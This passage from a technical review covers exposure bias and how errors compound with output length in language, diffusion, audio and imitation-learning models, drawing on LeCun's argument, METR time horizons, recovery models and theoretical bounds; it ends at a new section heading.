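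Distillation, the training of a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, avoids part of this difficulty because the teacher's prediction is the target by definition. *DistillLens* (2026) computes the excess error this way. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about images, and finds that the student's accumulated error exceeds its error on histories from the data by a steadily growing margin.

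Other recent work casts doubt on how far self-recovery goes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares Qwen3 language models with a larger one, Qwen3-14B, which serves as the oracle. The gap between their predictions jumps at the first unsupported claim in a text and stays raised for some time. The model's own uncertainty also jumps but falls by half within one token, so the model becomes confident again well before its predictions return to the oracle's. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because recovering grammatical English after a jumble of words is a different task from recovering the facts after a fluent false statement. The paper also reports that such errors snowball faster in bigger models, so scale alone may not remove the problem.

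Together, these results support a real effect that is small over a few dozen words of ordinary text and larger over several hundred. How fast the total effect grows is a separate question, and the answer depends on assumptions about how a model behaves after a mistake.

### Exposure bias across denoising steps

A diffusion model takes its own output as input even when it generates a single image. In training, the network's input at each noise level is a real image with fresh noise, αₖx + σₖε. In sampling, its input is the result of the previous denoising step, including that step's errors, so the partly denoised image serves as the history. A video model therefore has two sources of exposure bias, one across denoising steps and one across frames.

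*SOAR* (2026) analyzes the effect in a sampler that takes K steps. Each error shifts the image slightly, so the network makes its next prediction from a different image than it otherwise would have, and small errors can add up. The paper concludes that the gap grows with the number of steps. *Few-Step Diffusion Sampling Through Instance-Aware Discretizations* (2026), however, describes the damage as greatest with few steps. Both can be true, since a sampler with few steps makes a larger error at each step, while a sampler with many has more opportunities to pass errors on.

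*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning et al., 2023) introduced the idea of exposure bias to image diffusion. It described the bias as the difference between the noisy images used in training and those the sampler produces at the same noise level, and proposed adding extra noise to the network's inputs during training.

*Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) argues that this description is too loose and gives a more specific cause. The network receives a noise level along with each image, and in training the two always match. With αₖ = 0.8 and σₖ = 0.6, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78. If sampling errors leave an image with a ratio of 1.6, the network still receives the label for 1.78 and removes too little noise. The input can be unfamiliar even if the network has often trained on images with that much noise,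 because those images had a different label.

Measuring the bias is easier here than in text because the training program can construct both the ideal input and the one that sampling would produce. *Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification* (2026) measures it for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move towards a clean one. During training, the program simulates one sampling step, substitutes the result for the ideal input, and records how much the prediction changes.

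The most recent work corrects the error during sampling. At each step, *PEEK* (2026) makes a provisional update and runs the network an extra time on the less noisy result. It then uses this second prediction to correct the original update.

### Filling in several words at once

Masked diffusion applies the same idea to text, with masks that hide words as the noise. Generation starts with every position masked. At each step, the network predicts all the hidden words and the sampler fills in some of them. The network is trained on real sentences with random words masked, so the visible words are always correct. During generation, it has to rely on words it predicted in earlier steps, which may be wrong.

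Filling in several positions together causes errors even if the network is perfect, as Uziel, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) show in *CRoCoDiL* with a two-word language. Its only sentences are "cat meows" and "dog barks", each with probability one half. When both words are masked, the correct probabilities are 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog" in the first position, and 50% for "meows" and 50% for "barks" in the second. The network outputs exactly these. But the sampler draws the two words independently:

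| | meows | barks |
|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 25% | 25% |
| **dog** | 25% | 25% |

"Cat barks" comes out a quarter of the time and "dog meows" another quarter, so half the outputs are sentences the language doesn't contain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this one is log 2, about 0.69, and no further training can reduce it. Filling in one word at a time avoids the problem, since after "cat" the network gives "meows" a probability of 1.

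In a longer text, the next step has to condition on "cat barks", a history with zero probability under the data distribution. The independent draws create this history, and exposure bias concerns what the network does with it afterwards. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that filling in dependent words independently always biases the samples to some degree. Checking every combination exactly would remove this bias, but the computation required grows exponentially. Methods that need less computation, such as masking doubtful words again, cannot guarantee the correct distribution.

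*MemDLM* (2026) measures the consequences with a ratio much like the one He and colleagues used. The numerator is the model's loss on the remaining masked words when it has filled in the visible ones itself, and the denominator is its loss when the visible words come from the real text. In a standard masked diffusion model, the ratio rises steeply over the denoising steps. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes exposure bias as particularly severe in diffusion language models because they generate tokens in parallel, and adds that models that write one token at a time can correct themselves through long reasoning. The paper's model can change words it has already filled in.

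Some masked diffusion models also train on sentences in which random words replace the correct ones. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) argues that this prepares them poorly for the errors that occur in use. In its illustration, the model has to fill in a word that depends on "France". Replacing "France" with "banana" only makes the model less certain, and it still gives "Eiffel" a probability of 0.33, whereas replacing it with "Japan" leads the model to give "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91. A model's own mistakes are usually like "Japan", plausible and consistent with the surrounding words. The same difference limits what He and colleagues can establish with shuffled histories, because shuffled words seldom point to any particular wrong continuation.

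### Audio tokens and compressed text

Audio models can suffer far more from exposure bias than the early text experiments suggest. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2025) trained small models to turn noisy recordings into clean speech, representing the sound as a sequence of tokens. It measured the share of words that a speech recogniser transcribed differently in the model's output than in the clean original. With tokens from a system called EnCodec, this was 18.3% when the model received the true earlier tokens and 37.5% when it received its own.

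This comparison exaggerates the harm, as it does in translation, because true tokens reveal part of the answer. But a short final phase of training without teacher forcing reduced the 37.5% to 24.0%, with no true tokens at test time. That closed about 70% of the gap, which suggests that most of the gap came from the training mismatch.

Della Libera and colleagues attribute the large effect to parallel prediction. EnCodec represents each moment of sound with four tokens, which the model predicts together. If each token independently had a 90% chance of being right, all four would be right only 66% of the time. With a different kind of token that needs only one per moment, the error rose less, from 20.8% to 27.7%. They did not run a matching experiment on text, so the contrast with text relies on earlier studies that used other models and measures.

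*Denoising Blocks, Not Tokens* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence both for exposure bias and for its limits. The paper's system compresses 1,024 tokens of text into 64 vectors, called latents. A diffusion model generates the latents in groups, each conditioned on the groups before it, and a decoder turns the latents into text.

The decoder's results show how much harm a mismatch can do. It was first trained only on latents computed from real text, some with random noise added. When given latents from the diffusion model, it wrote text with a perplexity of 127, as scored by GPT-2 Large, compared with about 15 for real text. Further training on latents predicted by a diffusion model lowered the perplexity to 26.6, with the generator unchanged. As with the masked words, adding random noise during training had not prepared the decoder for a model's errors.

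Feeding latents back to the generator also seems to do harm. Perplexity was 31.7 when the model produced latents one at a time and 24.7 when it produced them in groups of four, even though producing them one at a time gives each prediction the most context. Feng and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to the model conditioning on its own output for 64 rounds instead of 16.

They then gave the generator 32 or 48 latents from a real document and let it continue in groups of eight. It often kept the style and general topic for two or three groups, but lost a named subject, such as the person the text was about, in the first group it generated. This result comes from only eight continuations. When the model generated that first group, its entire history was real, so the mismatch between real and generated histories cannot explain the loss. The model had not learned to carry the subject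 forward even from a correct history, and training it on its own outputs would not by itself fix that.

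## How errors compound with length

Even if mistakes are rare, a long enough output will probably contain one. The harm depends on what happens after the mistake. Researchers have made different assumptions about this, and their conclusions range from success rates that shrink exponentially with length to no effect of length at all.

### LeCun's argument

In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that models that generate one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. All possible token sequences form a tree, and the correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. On a later slide, LeCun (2024) gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, and adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

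The formula rests on three premises:

- Every step has the same chance of a mistake, however long the output already is.
- Mistakes are independent, so one mistake neither raises nor lowers the chance of another.
- The model never recovers, so a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

Write p = 1 − e for the accuracy per step. Then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. To find the length at which success has fallen to a chosen level s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms:

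t · ln(p) = ln(s), so t = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses "horizon" for the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. At 99% accuracy per step, the horizon for a 50% success rate is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps for a 50% chance of success | Steps for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
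| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When accuracy is high, the number of steps at which a model has a 50% chance of success is close to 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. LeCun draws a pessimistic conclusion from the formula, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it also supports an optimistic one. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step scores only slightly better on a short test, but it can complete tasks ten times as long.

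Few people dispute the algebra. The open question, according to Miranda (2026) in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, is whether the errors of real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that explicitly assumes independent errors. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

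Of the three premises, independence matters least. By the chain rule, the probability of no mistake in t steps is exactly

(1 − e₁) · (1 − e₂) · … · (1 − eₜ)

where eᵢ is the chance of a mistake at step i if there has been none so far. This holds whether or not mistakes are independent. If none of these chances is below 1%, success falls at least as fast as 0.99ᵗ. Without recovery, the only escape from exponential decay is an error rate that shrinks as the output gets longer.

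The average error rate per token could fall as answers get longer if only a few tokens carry any risk. Once the method of a proof is chosen, for example, much of the wording may be routine. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains only ten risky decisions, each with a 1% chance of a mistake. It succeeds about 90% of the time. An answer twice as long with only two more risky decisions still succeeds about 89% of the time.

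*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves an upper bound on accumulated error when each output token depends only on its neighbours, and a lower bound when tokens depend on one another across the whole text. Majumdar's example of short-range dependence is code, and his example of long-range dependence is creative writing. Code is a debatable example, since a line of a program often depends on a definition hundreds of lines earlier.

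### Whether the error rate stays constant

Testing this premise requires tasks of many lengths. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. If the rate is constant, the 50% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) is a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two horizons were 15 and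 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth as long as the same models' 50% horizons.

These ratios are lower than a constant failure rate predicts, and success declines more gradually as tasks get longer. Ord later adopted the view that the chance of failure falls during a task, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve cannot support this view because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. These differences can flatten the overall curve even if the failure rate stays constant within each task. If a model never fails on half of all tasks and fails at a constant 2% per minute on the rest, it succeeds on 62% of tasks at 69 minutes and 50% at 693 minutes. A constant 1% per minute on every task would give 50% and 0.1%.

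Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two 30-minute runs both succeed equals the chance that one 60-minute run succeeds. This holds for every failure rate, so it also holds for an average over easy and hard tasks. If two 30-minute runs both succeed more often than one 60-minute run does, the failure rate rises within tasks.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the ten strongest models in the newer data set, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs at 30 minutes typically matched the chance of succeeding in a single run at about 43 minutes, which suggests a rising failure rate. However, the result is not statistically clear for any of these models when the analysis is restricted to tasks that people completed while being timed. The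 test also assumes that a model's repeated runs are independent. The same pattern would appear if the difficulty of tasks for a model grew faster than the time people need to complete them.

The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily on longer ones. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

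Experiments that count a model's own steps avoid this problem, and they suggest that the error rate rises. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum, looking up and adding one number at each turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. One reason is that mistakes in the history make further mistakes more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the failure rate of language-model agents accelerates over a task. A constant error rate is therefore a useful baseline, but it is probably too optimistic for models that work through many steps without checking them.

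### What recovery changes

The length of the tasks that models complete has grown quickly. In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The exact figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would barely change.

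A small enough error rate can explain any horizon, so long horizons alone do not refute LeCun's formula. If failure is equally likely in every human-minute, a rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 27 hours means that the chance of failure per minute fell from about 1.1% to 0.04%. The formula is much less plausible at the level of tokens, where LeCun applied it. To have an even chance of completing a million-token run, an agent could make a fatal mistake on no more than about 7 tokens in 10 million. Agents make mistakes far more often than that, for example by writing code that fails a test, so they must be able to recover from most of them.

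*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the action that had failed.

A small calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a model that is on the right track goes wrong at 1% of steps, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track at 10% of steps. Then the probability of being on track after t steps is

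0.91 + 0.09 · 0.89ᵗ

In this example, the probability of being correct at a given step settles at 91% when the model can recover from errors. Without recovery, it would fall to 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. Miranda proposes fitting models with recoverable errors to real data and comparing them with LeCun's formula.

An external verifier can also help a model recover from errors. Majumdar analyses an ideal verifier that checks the output at intervals and corrects the errors it finds. For example, in a task of 100 steps with 99% accuracy per step, a model needs 2.7 full attempts on average, or 273 steps, if the verifier checks only at the end. If the verifier checks after every ten steps and the model repeats only the blocks that failed, it needs about 111 steps. These figures assume that the verifier never errs, which is realistic for a formal proof but not for an essay.

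### When the first mistake ruins the rest

LeCun's formula counts an answer as either right or wrong. For a policy that drives a car, the number of bad steps matters more. Suppose a policy imitates an expert for T steps and makes mistakes on a fraction ε of steps as long as it stays in situations the expert would reach.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. If it recovers from every mistake immediately, the expected number of bad steps is εT, which is 1 for a 1% error rate and 100 steps. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also bad. Step t is then bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, the chance of at least one mistake in the first t steps, and the expected number of bad steps in 100 rises to about 37.

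| Steps | Each mistake repaired at once | First mistake ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

While the chance of any mistake is still small, doubling the length of a sequence roughly quadruples the expected number of bad steps, because a mistake becomes twice as likely and ruins twice as many steps on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a policy makes at most about εT² additional bad steps over T steps, where ε is its error rate on the expert's histories, and that an environment with only three states can produce this quadratic growth. The bound has to allow for the worst case because ε does not measure how the policy behaves after it leaves those histories.

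Recoverability, written μ, measures where a real task lies between the two columns of the table. It is the total reward lost when the policy takes one wrong action at the worst possible moment and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If each good step earns one point, μ is about 1 for a car that veers slightly within its lane, because the expert steers back straight away. If the car can drive off a cliff at the first of 100 steps, μ is 100.

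Recoverability determines how much an interactive expert can help. In offline imitation, the policy learns only from recorded demonstrations. In interactive imitation, the expert also labels the situations that the policy reaches by itself, as in an algorithm called DAgger. Suppose the policy is one of M candidates, one of which is the expert's own policy, and there are n demonstrations or interactive episodes. Apart from constant factors, the classical bounds on the lost reward are

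- offline, choosing the policy with the fewest mistakes: T² · log(M) / n
- interactive: μ · T · log(M) / n

With T = 100 and log(M) = 10, offline learning needs 100,000 demonstrations to keep the loss to one point. Interactive learning needs 1,000 episodes if μ = 1, but it has no advantage if μ = 100, because then even the expert cannot recover from a mistake.

### When length does no harm

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra proved that a policy trained offline with the log loss can avoid the quadratic growth in these bounds. Offline imitation therefore does not always get disproportionately worse with length, although the bounds seemed to show that it does.

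The proof uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible sequences, of the square root of the product of the sequence's probabilities under the two distributions. This sum is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no sequence is possible under both. The squared distance is 2 − 2 × this sum. If the distance is close to 0, someone who reads a single output can barely tell which distribution it came from.

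Small differences add up over a sequence. The squared distance between one toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.01. Between 100 tosses of each, it is 0.80. A guarantee for whole sequences is therefore much stronger than a guarantee for single steps.

The argument has two parts. If one of the M candidates is exactly right, training with the log loss on n demonstrations gives

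squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 · log(M/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. And if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation,

lost reward ≤ 4R × squared Hellinger distance

where R is the largest total reward a sequence can earn. The length T does not appear in either inequality. Suppose there are a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, δ is 1%, and each sequence earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The combined guarantee in the paper then puts the policy's success rate within about 1.5 percentage points of the expert's, whether the sequences have 10 steps or 10,000.

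The proof bounds the probability that the policy ever disagrees with the expert, so it does not need to analyze what happens after a mistake. Until the first disagreement, both have the same history, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control. The proof can therefore bound it using only the expert's histories. In the worst case, a disagreement can lose the whole reward R, but the log loss makes disagreements rare enough for this not to matter.

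This is consistent with the fall from 99% to 37% over 100 steps, because LeCun's formula describes a single model whose accuracy per step stays fixed as its outputs get longer. The theorem instead compares policies, each trained on demonstrations as long as the outputs it has to produce. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so they can lower the error rate per step. The theorem gives no guarantee for a model that writes sequences much longer than those it trained on.

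The guarantee depends on shared parameters, such as the weights that a transformer applies at every position. If each step had its own predictor, log(M) would grow in proportion to T, which would bring back the factor of T. Interaction with the expert can still help in that setting, but it generally cannot when parameters are shared, because Foster and colleagues construct a problem with only two candidates and μ = 1 in which every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n.

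If each good step earns a point, R equals T and the lost reward grows linearly with length, so the reward lost per step stays the same without more demonstrations. The guarantee weakens when the expert's choices are random, as they are in human text. Halving the lost reward can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each good step also earns a point, keeping the total lost reward fixed requires a number of demonstrations that grows with T².

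Learned policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game did no worse on longer tasks, and in the Atari game they did slightly better. Length also had little effect in small language-generation experiments, although the results were less uniform.

### When no model in the class is right

The guarantee assumes that the class is well specified, meaning that one of the candidates matches the true distribution exactly. No language model is likely to match the distribution of all human text, so in practice the class is probably misspecified.

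A toy example shows why misspecification can make length harmful again. Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus are in Finnish, the rest are in English, and training selects one of two models. Model A is perfect in English, but its log loss in Finnish is 5 per token above the minimum. Model B's log loss is 0.04 per token above the minimum in both languages. Averaged over the corpus, the excess is 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B, so next-token training selects B.

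A is the better choice for generation. Its only fault is that it almost never writes in Finnish, so its squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is about 0.01 at any length. B's small errors add up with every token. If they are similar throughout, its squared distance is about 0.2 for texts of 10 tokens and 1.3 for texts of 100, out of a maximum of 2. Log loss penalizes A for every token of a Finnish document, while the Hellinger distance penalizes it only once for the whole document.

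In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They compare the trained model with the best one in the class:

trained model's squared distance ≤ C × best model's squared distance + an error that vanishes with more data

The approximation factor C describes how much training magnifies the unavoidable error. For the log loss, C grows at least linearly with the length T and can be infinite in the worst case. C must also grow at least linearly with T for any other objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used in interactive imitation. Suppose the best model has a squared distance of 0.001. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee for the trained model is then 0.1 at 100 steps and almost uninformative at 2,000.

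The training data contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator compares candidate models on whole sequences and keeps C constant at any length, but it has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation at the same time, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also studied simple models that apply a softmax to fixed features. No efficient algorithm for these models can make C grow more slowly than every power of T, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When there are only two tokens, more computation can reduce C to about T/K for any fixed number K.

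It is unclear how much this matters for current language models, because the theorem describes the worst case and nobody knows how far the best available model is from the true distribution of text. Larger models can represent more distributions, which should make the unavoidable error smaller, but any remaining error can still grow with length.

### When errors have a size

Video frames and steering angles are numbers, so what compounds is the size of the errors. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TriTD*, bound the error of a video model that generates a clip block by block. Leaving out a term for the difference between training and generation noise, and taking the worst case, their bound is

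e(c) = ε + L · e(c − 1), with e(0) = 0

- e(c) is the error in block c.
- ε is the new error that the model makes even with a perfect history.
- L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the model can multiply a difference in its history when it produces the next block.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives e(c) = ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᶜ⁻¹). The result depends heavily on whether L is above or below 1. With ε = 1:

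| Block | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

Suppose each block adds one unit of new error and multiplies the error it inherits by L. With L = 0.9, old errors fade, and the error in each block levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. With L = 1, every error persists at full size. With L = 1.1, errors grow exponentially. Early errors do the most harm because they pass through the most blocks. With L = 1, an error in the first of 100 blocks contributes 100 times as much to the error summed over all blocks as the same error in the last.

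These figures are upper limits, because L describes the worst possible error and a typical error may grow more slowly. Pixel values also have a limited range, so a real video would become unrecognisable long before its error reached 137,796.

When a robot learns by imitating an expert, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even if the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies out by itself. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for experts that act smoothly and without randomness, in systems that are stable both with and without the expert's control. For some of these problems, any policy that is also smooth and deterministic makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding the same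 amount of random noise in every situation doesn't help.

This happens because the learned policy reacts to its own errors. A stable system left alone behaves like L = 0.9, but a policy that reacts to a deviation in the wrong way can raise the combined factor above 1. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each expert's reactions keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Any reactions the learner chooses will destabilise one of the two systems, while doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. In their simulation of such a problem, the expert never deviates in one particular direction, so the demonstrations do not show how to correct a deviation there. Over time, the learned policies all did worse than a policy that took no action.

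The optimistic theorem of Foster and colleagues assumes that training can bring the model's distribution over whole sequences close to the true one in Hellinger distance. The pessimistic results do not need this assumption; Ross and Bagnell assume only a low error rate per step. The assumption can fail under misspecification, because next-token training may not find a close model even if one exists. It can also fail with continuous actions, where even an excellent policy can be at the maximum distance from the expert. If the expert always steers by exactly 5 degrees and the policy by 5.001, they never take the same action, so their distributions do not overlap.

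Continuous control is sometimes easier. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a policy controlling a walking robot with continuous actions did no worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, because the data then show how to correct small deviations. In their simulation, a policy based on a diffusion model accumulated less error than ordinary behaviour cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at a time and carries them out without looking at new observations, reduced the error further with chunks of four or eight actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately varied demonstrations, on the grounds that a better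 learning algorithm alone cannot prevent exponential error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, neither a different algorithm nor a different kind of policy can guarantee success from expert demonstrations alone.

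## Continuing a flawed history faithfully

Language models make more mistakes when their history already contains mistakes. This can happen for two reasons. The history may be unfamiliar, so that training did little to determine the next prediction. Or it may be familiar, and the model correctly predicts more errors because error-filled texts in the training data usually go on to contain more. The output can look the same in both cases, but more training data from the same source would help only when the history is unfamiliar.

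### A perfect model of imperfect transcripts

Imagine a corpus of transcripts in which clerks keep a running total. Careful clerks wrote 90% of the transcripts and get 1% of their entries wrong. Careless clerks wrote the other 10% and get half of their entries wrong. The transcripts don't name their authors, so a model that fits the corpus perfectly has to infer the type of clerk from the history. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

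| History so far | Chance that the clerk is careless | Chance that the next entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10% | 5.9% |
| One entry, correct | 5% | 3.6% |
| One entry, wrong | 85% | 43% |
| Ten entries, all correct | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Ten entries, one wrong | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Ten entries, five wrong | almost 100% | 50% |

All these predictions are correct for the corpus, and more data of the same kind would only confirm them. But the model predicts what a clerk would write, when a user wants the right total.

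This explanation cannot by itself account for a rise in a real model's average error rate during a rollout, unless the transcripts the model learned from also get worse as they go on. At every position in the corpus, 5.9% of entries are wrong, and the perfect model's own rollouts have the same error rate throughout. A wrong entry raises the risk of later errors in some rollouts, correct entries lower it in others, and the two effects cancel on average.

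*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which the average does rise. The chance of failure at step t is a baseline q plus a constant c times the expected number of earlier errors, which works out to

q · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the chance of an error reaches 10.9% at step 50, and the expected number of errors in 50 steps is 2.1 instead of 0.5. In this formula, errors raise the risk, but correct steps never lower it below q, so they don't offset the errors. The paper presents the formula as a rough approximation and does not fit it to data.

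### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how real models respond to errors in their history. The prompt for their running-sum task contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up that word's number, add it to the running total and report the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals after those two words are 88 and 57. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

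Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This could be because the history was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors, an effect called self-conditioning.

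With a completely correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 in all of them, and more errors lowered it further. Scale did not reduce the effect of planted errors and seems to have increased it.

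Faithful inference predicts this difference. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their history, which helps when the history contains correct examples and hurts when it contains mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest the same link.

Faithful inference less easily explains another of their results, that accuracy also fell over the task when the sampler always chose the most probable token. In the clerk example, even a careless clerk is right half the time. If the wrong entries are spread over many totals, the correct total is still the most probable one, so a perfect model that always chose the most probable total would make no mistakes. The real models may instead have been getting worse at the calculation itself. But the researchers ran this check without planted errors, so length could account for some of the fall.

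Planted errors also make a history less familiar to the model. Few documents contain long columns of sums with random mistakes, and a model's own mistakes may follow a different pattern. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to correct artificial errors were much worse at correcting their own. So although the running-sum experiment shows that the content of the history matters and not only its length, it cannot fully separate the effect of errors from the effect of unfamiliarity.

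### Thinking, checking and forgetting

Thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier errors. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, up to all of them. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

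Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not stop them from making more mistakes after a history with planted errors. In this test, the earlier reasoning stayed in the history with its errors, so the result fits both explanations.

Instructions to check and recalculate the previous total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks made them run out of context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Thinking models from the Qwen3 family gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

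Removing old turns worked better. With a sliding window, the model sees only the last few turns, and Gemma3 12B could continue the task for longer with smaller windows. A smaller window removes old errors but also shortens the history, so this result does not show how much of the gain comes from less self-conditioning. The result also depends on the task, because a running sum needs only the previous total and the new number, whereas a program or a story may depend on something much earlier.

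### Losing count

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports separate scores for several parts of a similar task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records one at a time, and its own answers stayed in the history. For each record, it had to write the record's number in the sequence, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

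The model numbered the records correctly in all 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in every run, although it made about as many addition mistakes as before. A list of the codes seen so far, which was relevant to the task, also made it lose count in every run. Faithful inference cannot explain the first miscount, because the history contained no wrong count before it. The extra text must have disrupted the prediction in some other way.

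Once the count was wrong, the model usually continued from the wrong number. In a further test, Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts partway through a run. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when he checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The model carried one mistake forward rather than making new mistakes more often. Simply adding one to the last number would give the same result. When a program stated the correct count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps.

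The same reminder also prevented the irrelevant text from making the model lose count. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 with neutral filler of the same length, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the model lost count, four stayed correct to the end after this single reminder, and another four recovered but then lost count again.

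The model also got worse at recognising duplicates, and its error rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps whose history contained no errors of any kind, though this left just five late errors on each of the two machines he used. This is weak evidence that some of the decline in long tasks is not due to self-conditioning.

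### Defending an early answer

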